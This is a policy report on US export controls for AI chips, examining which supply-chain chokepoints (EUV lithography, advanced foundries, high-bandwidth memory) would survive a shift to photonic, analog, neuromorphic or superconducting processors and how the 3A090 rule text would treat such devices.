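# Preparing AI chip controls for an unlikely change in computing hardware

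## How control of AI computing came to depend on a few chip factories

AI chip controls are government rules about who may buy the processors that train and run large AI models, and who may buy the machines that make those processors. The United States has written most of them, mainly to target China, and has changed them almost every year since 2022. The controls rely on chip production being unusually concentrated. Most of the world's advanced AI chips come from the factories of one Taiwanese company, which depends on a machine that only one Dutch company builds. A government with influence over two or three firms can therefore affect how much AI computing a rival country gets.

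Controlling AI computing through a few chip factories works as long as AI runs on the kind of chip those factories make. Researchers and start-ups are developing processors that calculate with light, analog currents or superconducting circuits, and older, far more common factories could make some of these devices. If one of them replaced today's AI chips, much of the control system would apply to products that a rival no longer needed.

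### From a transistor to a supply chain

A digital chip is made of tiny electrical switches called transistors. Almost all digital chips use a design called CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor), which pairs two opposite types of transistor so that the signal that turns one on turns the other off. Because one of the pair is always off, hardly any current flows while the circuit is idle, and the chip uses most of its power when transistors switch. This low power use let designers pack billions of transistors onto one piece of silicon without overheating it. AI chips use them mostly to multiply large grids of numbers, which is most of the computation in a neural network.

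Chip factories, or fabs, print transistors by lithography. A machine projects the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Other machines then etch away or deposit material along the pattern, and the cycle repeats for dozens of layers. Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. The most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometers, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometers. A fab without EUV can achieve some of the finer detail that EUV allows by exposing the same layer several times with slightly different patterns, but this takes longer and ruins more chips.

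Chipmakers group their manufacturing processes into "nodes" labeled in nanometers, with smaller numbers for more advanced processes. The label once gave the size of the smallest feature on the chip, but it stopped matching any real dimension long ago. In this report, nodes of 28 nanometers and above count as mature. They use flat, or planar, transistors and supply chips for cars, appliances and many other products. At roughly 16 or 14 nanometers and below, manufacturers raise the transistor off the surface or wrap its control electrode around it, which reduces current leakage. High-end AI chips come from nodes of 7 nanometers and below.

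Few companies do all of this themselves. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The most important foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. The finished processor then goes into a package with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep it running. The packaged chip usually goes to a hyperscaler, a company such as Amazon or Microsoft that runs very large data centers.

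*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) shows that a few companies dominate the supply chain for advanced AI chips. In 2020 TSMC held about 90 percent of the foundry market at 10 nanometers and below, and Samsung held the rest. Their combined share was lower, at 74.3 percent, across all nodes, including older ones. Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for data center graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. Newcomers cannot quickly enter the market for the most advanced chips, since EUV alone took several decades and billions of dollars to develop. The report also notes an argument that other methods could produce high-end chips, though with a significant loss of efficiency.

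### The case for governing compute

An AI developer needs computing power (known in the field as "compute"), data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues ask which of these a government could control. Once someone publishes a dataset or an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. A chip is a physical object, and two labs cannot use the same capacity at once. Sastry and colleagues rate each input on detectability, excludability, quantifiability and supply chain concentration, and only compute rates high on all four. They argue that a government that controlled compute could see who is building large systems, steer capacity toward some uses and away from others, and enforce its rules by withholding chips.

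Only supply chain concentration is strictly a property of the factories. The other properties depend on that concentration to different degrees, so a change of hardware would affect some more than others.

Large AI data centers can be detected because of their size. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, storage and networking. The buildings can cover several football fields, and only about 140 data centers of roughly 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Sastry and colleagues concede that some operators could hide one underground or inside another industrial site. Detection depends on the chips using a lot of power, regardless of who made them, so a processor that did the same work on a hundredth of the electricity would be much easier to hide.

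In the report, excludability means that whoever holds a chip can keep other people from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. This is true of any machine, including a photonic one. Export controls depend on a stronger kind of excludability, because they have to keep a whole country from getting the chips at all, which is feasible only when there are few sellers. A change of hardware might remove this stronger kind.

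Chips are quantifiable because they are easy to count and have ratings, such as operations per second and memory bandwidth, that regulators can use to set thresholds. New hardware would also be easy to count, but the same units might not apply. The US rules measure digital operations of a fixed bit length, and analog or optical processors do not naturally work in such operations.

Concentrated production strengthens the rest of the authors' case for controlling AI through chips. If one company makes nearly every advanced chip, a government can find out roughly how many exist and where they first went. The authors add that the supply chain could change over time. If other hardware displaced today's chips, much of their case would still hold, but it would lose the concentrated production that current export controls rely on most.

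### The layers of US control

Before 2018, American firms could sell China much of what a chip industry needs. US exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The first Trump administration began by blacklisting particular Chinese firms, including Huawei. In 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and administers these controls, claimed authority over chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology, software or equipment. This authority, known as the foreign direct product rule, extends US law to chip factories in Taiwan because they use American tools.

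On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved from naming firms to controlling whole classes of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised those controls, partly because Nvidia had designed chips for China that fell just under the first thresholds. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to memory and more equipment.

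A foundry also knows whose designs it is printing, so it is a useful place to check customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires a foundry to presume that an advanced chip from a designer without approved or authorized status is a controlled AI chip, unless the presumption is rebutted in one of several ways. The newest control covers renting, since a Chinese company can use a chip without owning it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the November 2026 rule, which requires a license for chips going to data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

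Controls on finished chips have been the least stable. In August 2025 BIS approved sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip cut down for that market, in return for 15 percent of the proceeds going to the US government. In January 2026 it stopped presuming denial for the H200, a much stronger chip, and began to review license applications case by case. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, list the conditions, including a cap on shipments to China at half the volume of equivalent shipments to US users. They also report an estimate that the policy would allow Chinese buyers to get just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that China's own fabs were likely to make that year. That is a rough measure, but it suggests that limited factory capacity was still a major constraint on China in early 2026.

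| Layer | Since | Where it takes hold | Status in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | October 2022 | Sale and shipment | In force; case-by-case review of H200-class chips for China since January 2026; five more countries need licenses since November 2026 | Congressional Research Service; Tang and Tran; Morrison Foerster |
| High-bandwidth memory | December 2024 | Sale and shipment | In force for China; outside the remote-access rule | Congressional Research Service; Morrison Foerster |
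| Manufacturing equipment | October 2022, wider in 2023 and 2024 | Supply of the fab | In force; the US negotiated similar controls with Japan and the Netherlands | Congressional Research Service |
| Foundry checks | January 2025 | Orders to the fab | In force; fewer ways to clear some designers' chips since November 2026 | Bureau of Industry and Security; Morrison Foerster |
| Remote access | November 2026 | The data center | In force since November 19; open for comment until January 19, 2027 | Morrison Foerster |

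The November rule also formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce.

Congress may add more controls. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) lists four bills under consideration. One would give lawmakers more power over chip exports, another would make companies track where their chips are, and a third would give the Commerce Department authority over remote access to chips. The fourth, the MATCH Act, would press allied countries to restrict the sale and servicing of advanced chipmaking equipment for China. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple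 of these measures pass at up to 65 percent.

The Congressional Research Service lists mature-node technology among the parts of the supply chain that were still open to Chinese buyers as of August 2025. This gap in the controls is tolerable for ordinary AI chips because a mature fab cannot make competitive ones. It would be much larger if competitive AI hardware no longer needed an advanced fab.

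### An unlikely change

From here on, "displacement" means that post-CMOS hardware takes over a large share of frontier AI training or inference (running a trained model). Post-CMOS hardware does its main calculations with something other than digital CMOS logic. Two other outcomes may be announced in similar terms but would have quite different consequences. A photonic processor might win a niche, such as radar signal processing, without changing AI data centers. Or the new technology might improve CMOS systems, as optical links do when they carry data between ordinary chips. That would probably make advanced fabs more valuable, since each chip they produce could do more.

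The rest of this report assumes that a rival technology is unlikely to displace CMOS, but that the consequences would be serious if one did. The evidence that displacement is unlikely is mostly historical. IBM worked for years on superconducting logic and gave up in 1983. Seymour Cray turned to gallium arsenide for a supercomputer, and his company went bankrupt in 1995. By the time such rival devices approached the speed their inventors had promised, CMOS had improved too. There is no standard estimate of the odds. Sastry and colleagues list hardware progress among the limits of compute governance and advise governments to review periodically which technologies they control. Those who think displacement is more likely are largely the people building the rivals and their backers, who have an obvious stake in it, but their argument still deserves a hearing. They argue that CMOS is improving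 more slowly than it did, that AI uses more and more electricity, and that most AI computation consists of one operation that light and analog currents can, in principle, perform with very little energy.

Preparing for displacement takes up officials' time and burdens firms whose photonic parts mostly go into telecom networks, whether or not displacement happens. Roughly, preparation is worth up to *p* × *r* × *L*, where *p* is the chance of displacement over some period, *L* is the loss if it catches governments unprepared, and *r* is the share of that loss that preparing now would avoid. If we invent figures and suppose that the chance is 5 percent and half the loss is avoidable, preparation is worth up to 2.5 percent of *L*. That could be large or trivial, depending on how much a government values its chip controls. The difficult term is *r*, because some of what a government could do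 today it could also do in five years, after the first real signs of change. A government therefore has to decide how much to do now about an event that probably will not happen, when it could wait and know more.

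## Which supply-chain chokepoints would survive a change of hardware

How much a government should do early depends partly on which of its current controls would stop working. A processor that computes with light or analog current still needs memory, a package, converters that turn digital numbers into physical signals and back, and usually an ordinary chip to control it. Some of these parts come from the same few firms that supply today's AI hardware. Mature fabs in many countries can make others, and the leading supplier of at least one material is Chinese.

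A chokepoint can also survive but become much less effective. Suppose a new processor let an AI data center do the same work with a tenth as many advanced chips. TSMC would still make nearly all of those chips, but a country could do ten times as much AI work with each one it bought or smuggled.

### Photonic processors and the chips beside them

A photonic processor multiplies by dimming light. The brightness or phase of a beam represents an input number, and the beam passes through an element that transmits a set fraction of it. A detector then adds up the light from many of these elements. One pass of light through a grid of them can therefore multiply a list of inputs by all the weights (stored numbers) in one layer of a neural network, or by a block of those weights.

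Old factories can make these grids because light does not fit into very small structures. Most of the chips use infrared light with a wavelength of about 1,550 nanometers, and their parts typically measure micrometers to millimeters, according to *General-Purpose Photonic Computing Primitive for Contemporary Artificial Intelligence* (Ning, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Finer lithography would therefore help little. The US company Lightmatter reportedly made the optical part of its processor on a 90-nanometer process, according to *Controlling Light*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

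ACCEL, a chip from Tsinghua University in Beijing, is the best-known example of striking performance from an old manufacturing process. SMIC, China's largest foundry, made its electronic part at 180 nanometers. *All-analog photoelectronic chip for high-speed vision tasks* (Chen, Nazhamaiti et al., 2023) describes how ACCEL does part of its image processing on the light itself. The light passes through glass plates, etched with a pattern learned earlier on a computer, and lands on 1,024 sensors. The chip then adds or subtracts the sensors' currents. ACCEL sorted photographs into three categories (horses, ambulances and wardrobes) with 82 percent accuracy, using 72 nanoseconds and 4.4 nanojoules per image. Nvidia's A100 needed 0.26 milliseconds and 18.5 millijoules for the same accuracy.

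The often repeated claims that ACCEL is 3,000 times as fast as a graphics processor (GPU) and 4 million times as efficient come from those measurements. But Chen and colleagues fed the GPU, an A100, one image at a time, which leaves most of it idle. They also give a stricter estimate of ACCEL's speed, based on how many operations a standard digital network needs to reach the same accuracy, of about 300 trillion operations per second instead of about 4,550 trillion. The chip did not train a network or run a language model.

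Lightmatter and its Shanghai-based rival Lightelligence built more general machines and published both in *Nature* in early 2025. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua et al., 2026) compares the two, though all five of its authors work for Lightelligence. Lightelligence's PACE joins a 64-by-64 optical grid to a control chip made at 28 nanometers. It solved Ising problems, a type of optimization puzzle, about a hundred times as fast as commercial GPUs. Lightmatter's Envise has four 128-by-128 grids and control logic made at 12 nanometers. It ran image recognition, game-playing networks and BERT, an early language model that classifies text but doesn't hold conversations.

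Envise performed 65.5 trillion operations per second on just under 80 watts, or about 0.8 trillion per watt. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) puts leading GPUs somewhat below 5 trillion per watt. The comparison is rough because the precisions differ, but Envise was evidently not more efficient. Envise came closer than PACE to general AI work, but it also used more advanced electronics. PACE used a mature node for a much narrower task. Two devices are too few to establish a rule, but showing that photonics frees a country from advanced fabs would require a machine that handles Envise's range of work with electronics as mature as PACE's.

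### What is left for electronics

Matrix multiplication accounts for more than 90 percent of the operations in neural network inference, by CSIS's figure. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967, gives the most that speeding up one part of a job can do for the whole. If a fraction *f* of the running time becomes *s* times faster, then

speedup of the whole = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

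If *f* is 90 percent, optics that multiply 10 times faster make the whole job 5.3 times faster, and optics that multiply 100 times faster make it 9.2 times faster. Even if multiplication took no time, the job would be only 10 times faster, because the remaining tenth still runs on electronics at its old speed. Amdahl's law uses shares of time, but CSIS's figure counts operations. The remaining steps do little arithmetic but often wait for data, so on a GPU they can take more than a tenth of the time. If they take a fifth, the maximum speedup falls to 5 times.

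A country with only mature fabs would have to use slower chips for everything except multiplication. Suppose multiplication takes no time, and the other work accounts for a tenth of the running time on today's all-advanced system. If the slower chips take five times as long over that work as advanced chips would, the whole machine runs twice as fast as today's system. If they take ten times as long, the two systems are equally fast. Matching today's speed would be very valuable to a company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips, though worthless to one that can.

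Converters reduce the gain further. Suppose an optical grid of *N* by *N* elements holds its weights while *B* lists of inputs pass through it. The electronics make *N*² conversions to set the weights, then 2*N* for each list, half to send in the inputs and half to read the outputs. The grid does *N*²*B* multiplications, so each multiplication requires 1/*B* + 2/*N* conversions. With a single list, each multiplication requires more than one conversion, and the optics save nothing. With a thousand lists, a 16-by-16 grid needs one conversion for every 8 multiplications, and a 128-by-128 grid needs one for every 60. This agrees with an analysis described in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), which found that optical hardware saves energy mainly with large models and large batches.

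Language models make this harder because their attention step, which relates each word of a text to the others, multiplies two grids of numbers that both change with every input, so this step has no fixed weights. Ning and colleagues estimate that a scaled-up version of their design would perform 9.5 trillion operations per second per watt with fixed weights and 4.6 trillion when both grids change.

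Memory bandwidth limits how fast a model can answer a user, however fast the multiplier is. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 70 gigabytes, and the machine has to read nearly all of that to produce each token (a word or piece of a word) for one user. The high-bandwidth memory on Nvidia's H200 delivers 4.8 terabytes per second, which limits that user to about 69 tokens per second. Ordinary server memory, at 0.3 terabytes per second, allows about 4. Serving many users at once lets them share each reading of the weights, but no single user gets faster answers. Jon Peddie Research's *Remember optical computing* describes a photonic processor from the German company Q.ANT that keeps its weights, inputs and outputs in standard DRAM managed by a host computer. This design doesn't need high-bandwidth memory, but it receives data more slowly.

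### Optical results since 2025

Kalinin and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, avoid converters by keeping the signal analog while it circulates. In their machine, 16 tiny LEDs shine through a light modulator that stores the weights, 16 detectors sum the light, and analog circuits send the result around again until it settles. After training on an ordinary computer, it recognized handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The optical part held 256 weights, while the digital layers before and after it held 12,704. A version with 4,096 optical weights ran them a portion at a time. The team projects 500 trillion operations per second per watt for a larger machine, about a hundred times the efficiency of a GPU, but has not built it. The machine they built uses consumer-grade optics and electronics, with no part that only one firm can make.

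The chip that Ning and colleagues tested was made with a foundry's standard photonic design kit, so other customers could order something similar. It processed photographs and medical images and ran a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. Its heat-driven modulators limited it to 12,500 steps per second, while a GPU's clock runs at more than a billion cycles per second. In *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*, Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026) fitted a processor with a grid of nine inputs and three outputs into a standard server rack and connected it to PyTorch, the software that most AI researchers use.

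Training is harder than inference on a chip that computes with the brightness of light, because training sends errors backward through the network, and errors can be negative while brightness can't. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate*, got around this by splitting each number between two wavelengths and subtracting one detector reading from another. They used a 16-by-16 grid to train a network on 200 examples of XOR, a textbook two-class problem, and it reached 94 percent accuracy. The same grid then ran the matrix steps of BERT-mini, a small language model that sorted news stories into four topics. The model averaged 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 93 percent on an electronic computer. Electronics handled several other steps, including the normalization between layers.

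A 16-by-16 grid can process larger matrices in blocks. Ren and colleagues showed that precision holds up for a 256-by-256 matrix, which takes 256 blocks. The 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama model has many 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, each of which would take 65,536 blocks.

The British company Lumai has gone furthest toward running real language models with optics. In April 2026 it announced Iris Nova, a server that runs Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights in real time, according to Lumai's *A first for optical compute* (2026). The server sends light through open space instead of along a chip, and digital processors handle control and software. Lumai designed it for prefill, the stage in which a model processes the whole prompt at once and multiplication is the bottleneck. Optics help much less with decode, the stage in which the model generates its answer, because decode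 depends on memory.

In November 2026 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) agreed to install Lumai's servers in a test laboratory. In a press release carried by Photonics Online, *ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab Deploys Lumai's Optical Compute Technology*, Lumai describes them as a partner for silicon "rather than a replacement" and promises at least 16 times better energy efficiency per inference than silicon alone. Amdahl's law applies to energy as well as time. If the silicon that generates the answers is unchanged, a 16-fold saving is possible only where prefill originally used at least 94 percent of the energy. That could be true when a model reads a long document and gives a one-line answer, but hardly when it writes thousands of words of reasoning. The purpose of ARIA's laboratory is to test such claims independently on real workloads.

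### Analog memory and neuromorphic chips

Analog in-memory computing multiplies with electric current. Each memory cell, which can be phase-change memory or resistive RAM (*ROMER*, 2026), stores a weight as its conductance, meaning how easily current flows through it. A voltage on the cell produces a current equal to voltage times conductance, and the currents from a column of cells add up on a shared wire. Because the weights never leave the array, the chip does not have to fetch them for every token, so this approach threatens the memory chokepoint more directly than photonics does.

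Analog in-memory computing has done less to reduce dependence on advanced foundries. *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip*, cited in *Scaling Up Analog CIM* (2026), describes a compact language model running on a chip with raised transistors (FinFETs), which are more advanced than flat ones. The converters and digital logic around the memory arrays benefit from the smaller node, even if the memory cells do not.

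Flash memory may offer a different route. *3D-NAND-CIM* (2026) presents an analog building block that bonds stacked flash memory to a separate layer of circuits and holds 4.8 million weights per square millimeter. IBM's Albany center fabricated it, and the US defense research agency DARPA funded the work. At that density, an 8-billion-weight model would fit on about 1,700 square millimeters, roughly twice the area of the largest chip a lithography machine can print in one exposure. A trillion weights would take about three 300-millimeter wafers, not counting whatever else a complete processor needs. Flash makers increase density by stacking layers, so they depend more on etching and deposition machines, from firms such as Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, than on EUV lithography. China's main flash maker, YMTC, already bonds memory wafers to circuit wafers in its commercial products.

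Analog cells are noisy, and some types wear out with repeated writing, so they suit inference better than training, which rewrites the weights constantly. According to the review *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026), one advanced training method was first demonstrated on analog memory only in December 2025.

Neuromorphic chips, whose design draws on the brain, keep memory next to computation, and many send brief pulses only when an input changes. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) uses IBM's NorthPole as a main example. Sixteen NorthPole cards in one server ran a language model with 3 billion weights. Each card has 192 megabytes of on-chip memory, for a total of about 3 gigabytes, and the model's weights fill half of that at 4 bits each. At the same precision, a trillion-weight model would need about 2,600 cards just to store its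 weights.

IBM's NorthPole chip computes with digital CMOS and was made on a 12-nanometer process. Intel made its neuromorphic Loihi 2 chip on an early version of a process that uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Chips like these could run small models without high-bandwidth memory, but the foundry chokepoint would remain almost unchanged.

### Superconducting, thermodynamic and new-material chips

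Superconducting logic sends tiny voltage pulses through loops of niobium. Switching uses very little energy, but the circuits work only at about 4 degrees above absolute zero. Removing one watt of heat at that temperature takes at least 74 watts at room temperature in theory, and real refrigerators use several hundred. The circuits' features are a few hundred nanometers wide, so a fab can make them without EUV or the best DUV machines. A large machine would instead depend on refrigerators from a handful of firms, such as Sumitomo Heavy Industries and Bluefors, and on helium, which comes mostly from the United States and Qatar. Dense superconducting memory does not exist, so a machine for large models would also need ordinary memory nearby and fast links to it.

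Thermodynamic, or probabilistic, chips use the electrical noise that other chip designs suppress. Their cells flip at random between 0 and 1, with odds that depend on neighboring cells. This efficiently produces random samples for models that generate images or estimate uncertainty. The US start-up Extropic builds its cells from ordinary transistors, so a foundry still has to make them, though perhaps one with older equipment. The demonstrations published through 2025 were small, and it is unclear how much of a large language model's computation such chips could take over.

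Carbon nanotubes and two-dimensional materials (sheets a few atoms thick) would replace the silicon inside the transistor and leave digital logic as it is. Amdahl's law would not be an obstacle, because every step would speed up. The difficulty is manufacturing these transistors at scale. In 2019, a team led by MIT built a processor from about 14,000 nanotube transistors, and in 2025 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai built one from 5,900 molybdenum disulfide transistors. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors. Fitting that many on one chip would probably still require fine lithography, unless engineers learn to stack many layers of larger transistors.

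### The chokepoints compared

| Candidate | Node of devices so far | EUV machines | Foundries at 16 nm and below | High-bandwidth memory | Likely new bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photonic chips | Optics about 90 nm; control chips 28 or 12 nm | Not needed | Weaker; gone if 28 nm control chips suffice | Still needed for fast text generation | Lasers, special wafers, packaging |
| Open-space optics | Consumer-grade LEDs, modulators and detectors, in Microsoft's machine | Not needed | Weaker; digital processors remain | Still needed for fast text generation | Precise assembly |
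| Analog in-memory | 14 nm; flash version uses stacked memory | Not needed so far | Holds at 14 nm; unclear for flash | Weaker, since weights stay in place | Flash makers, wafer bonding |
| Neuromorphic | 12 nm (NorthPole); an EUV process (Loihi 2) | Needed for some | Holds | Not needed for small models | None obvious |
| Superconducting | A few hundred nanometers | Not needed | Weaker | Some ordinary memory needed | Refrigerators, helium |
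| Thermodynamic | Ordinary CMOS | Probably not needed | Unknown | Unknown | None obvious |
| Nanotube and 2D transistors | Far larger than today's silicon transistors | Probably needed for dense chips | Holds unless stacking works | Holds | Pure nanotubes, flawless films |

EUV lithography is the existing chokepoint most vulnerable to a change of hardware, because photonic, analog and superconducting devices can all be made without it. High-bandwidth memory should last longer as a chokepoint, because the optical machines still need fast memory, and only designs that keep weights inside the processor avoid that need. Packaging could become more important than it is now. PACE and Envise both use optical and electronic chips stacked or bonded with great precision, and Liu and colleagues expect larger machines to need even denser bonding.

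Allied countries would control some of the new bottlenecks, and China would control others. Silicon photonics uses wafers with a buried layer of glass, and the French company Soitec is their leading supplier. The lasers usually need indium phosphide, and China has required licenses to export it since February 2025. NanoLN, in the Chinese city of Jinan, is the leading supplier of wafers with the thin lithium niobate film that Ren and colleagues used, so China would hold the chokepoint if AI moved to that material.

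### China's plan to change lanes

Chinese economists were presenting photonics as a way past US controls by early 2023. CSIS quotes Chen Wenling of the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, a government-backed think tank, who thought an advantage in photonic chips could let China "change lanes and overtake." Yao Yang, then a dean at Peking University, predicted that photonic chips would make electronic ones obsolete. The head of Sintone, a Beijing firm, pointed out that making photonic chips does not require EUV. Yichen Shen, Lightelligence's founder, claimed in 2020 that photonics would let 28-nanometer electronics match the effect of 7-nanometer chips. PACE did use 28-nanometer electronics, but it solved Ising problems, which are very different from running a language model.

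In December 2025 the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission approved preparations for ten laboratories, including one for photonic computing chips, under Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Lightelligence, and one for brain-inspired optical computing (*关于上海市2025年度高水平机构建设运行计划“重点实验室”筹建立项的通知*, 2025). The photonic chip laboratory opened in June 2026. According to Jiang's *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab to power AI*, it will work on chip designs, optical components, the integration of photonics with silicon, algorithms and commercial uses.

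Zou Weiwen, the laboratory's director, is more cautious than the economists. Zou calls optical computing an important route to more computing power but says that "fundamental scientific challenges" keep the hardware from reaching its theoretical performance. One problem, Zou says in The Next Web's *China opens its first photonic computing lab* (2026), is the lack of mature software and algorithms that could use photonic hardware efficiently. Zou's laboratory depends on the technology's promise, so this caution is fairly strong evidence that photonic computers are not close to replacing GPUs.

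Shanghai is also planning research on both new and conventional hardware. Another list of planned laboratories, the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission's *上海市重点实验室拟筹建立项清单*, includes one for superconducting circuits and one for the light sources in lithography machines. A government sure that it was about to switch to different hardware would have less reason to work on lithography.

Soon after ACCEL appeared, CSIS judged that photonic chips would not replace electronic ones any time soon and were better seen as a complement to them. It expected optical links between chips to come first, with optical computing years, if not decades, away. Iris Nova suggests that "decades" was too cautious, at least for one stage of inference, but the industry has largely moved in the direction CSIS described. In *A New Kind of Computer* (2025), Lightmatter describes its photonic processor as a look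 ahead and says it is committed to connecting chips. In July 2026 Shen predicted that silicon photonic chips would rise from under 3 percent to over 30 percent of the chips in computing centers within five years. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *'Shanghai takes the lead'* (2026) describes that forecast alongside a project to build a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, in which electronic processors still do the arithmetic.

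Optical links could still weaken the controls without replacing today's chips. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (Madhavan, Carson and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulations of large groups of GPUs, photonic links improved performance 2.8 to 5.8 times where communication was the bottleneck. Buyers of the best GPUs would benefit too, but CSIS notes that where moving data is the main constraint, older chips with optical links could outperform newer chips without them. Lightelligence's Hummingbird AI accelerator already connects 28-nanometer chips optically, and Chinese fabs can make chips at that node.

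## What the present chip rules would catch and what they would miss

The United States could block many sales of a photonic or analog processor, even one that needs no advanced fab, if its export rules covered the device. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *The Commerce Control List* gives each type of controlled product an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Three entries matter most here: 3A090 for AI chips, 4A090 for computers that contain such chips, and 4A004, an older entry for unusual computers, including optical ones. If no entry covers a device, an exporter can usually ship it to an ordinary commercial buyer in China without a license.

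The wording of the rules matters for American products, foreign products that fall under US law, Chinese designs sent to foreign foundries, and data centers outside China that Chinese companies rent. Better wording would not affect a chip that a Chinese fab makes for a Chinese data center, because nobody exports it.

### How 3A090 measures a chip

3A090 covers integrated circuits with "digital processing units" above certain levels of performance. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

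TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all processing units on the chip.

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. The formula multiplies this by 2 because datasheets count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. TPP is therefore the datasheet's trillions of operations per second times the bit length of the longer input. If a chip works at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result. Nvidia's H200 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

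The other measure relates TPP to the size of the dies, the separate pieces of silicon inside a package:

performance density = TPP / area in square millimeters of the logic dies that use non-planar transistors.

Without a density test, a buyer could replace one controlled chip with several smaller ones that each stay under the main threshold. The density formula leaves out planar dies, so a designer can't lower a chip's density by adding a large piece of cheap, older silicon.

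| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b (lower tier) | 2400 to just under 4800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b (lower tier) | 1600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Both paragraphs exempt chips with a TPP below 4800 that nobody designed or marketed for data centers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 19 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), lists four main changes in its summary, none of which changes these formulas or thresholds. The rule did change which destinations need a license. On paper, the AI Diffusion Rule had required a license for 3A090.a chips going to any country. They now need one for China, Russia and the other members of three groups of countries of concern, except some close partners, and for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,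 Thailand and Brazil. In those five countries, US-headquartered companies are exempt if the exporter files reports.

A new kind of chip that did fall under 3A090.a would face stricter treatment than the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of sales to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, but only if the chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out in January 2026. A photonic processor launched in 2027 would not qualify, even if it fell below both limits.

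### Whether light and current count as digital

Most photonic and analog accelerators contain some digital circuits, and 3A090 is ambiguous about how to treat these chips. The entry's opening words better support a narrow reading, in which only the digital units count toward the threshold. The formula better supports a broad reading, in which any digital unit brings the chip under the entry and the total then covers "all processing units," including the optical or analog ones.

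The entry's history supports the narrow reading. The first version of 3A090, from October 2022, had a separate line for analog, optical and quantum computing units. It multiplied their trillions of operations per second by 8, as if they worked on 8-bit numbers, and applied the same threshold of 4800. To be covered, a chip also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced all four original performance tests with the present paragraphs, mainly to simplify the calculations. The US rules therefore explicitly covered fast optical chips for only about 13 months, and an exporter's lawyer could argue that the bureau meant to stop controlling them.

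Two other passages suggest that the rules may cover analog and optical chips. 3A090 lists "in-memory processors" among its examples, which sounds like a description of analog memory chips, but many in-memory processors are digital, so the example doesn't settle the matter. 4A090 covers analog and hybrid computers as well as digital ones, but only if they contain a chip that "meets or exceeds the limits" of 3A090. It would therefore cover an optical server that contains a powerful GPU. It would also cover a server whose only fast part is optical if "limits" means only the numerical thresholds, but not if being digital is one of the limits.

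A separate entry, 3A001, controls some optical chips for signal processing, but only those with a laser, a light detector and waveguides. Silicon doesn't emit light well, so many silicon photonic processors use a laser outside the chip and would not meet that description.

### How many bits a beam of light has

An analog signal has a level, not a bit length in the ordinary sense, and noise limits how precisely a detector can measure that level. A photonic chip's converters might produce 8-bit numbers while noise leaves only 5 or 6 bits of useful precision.

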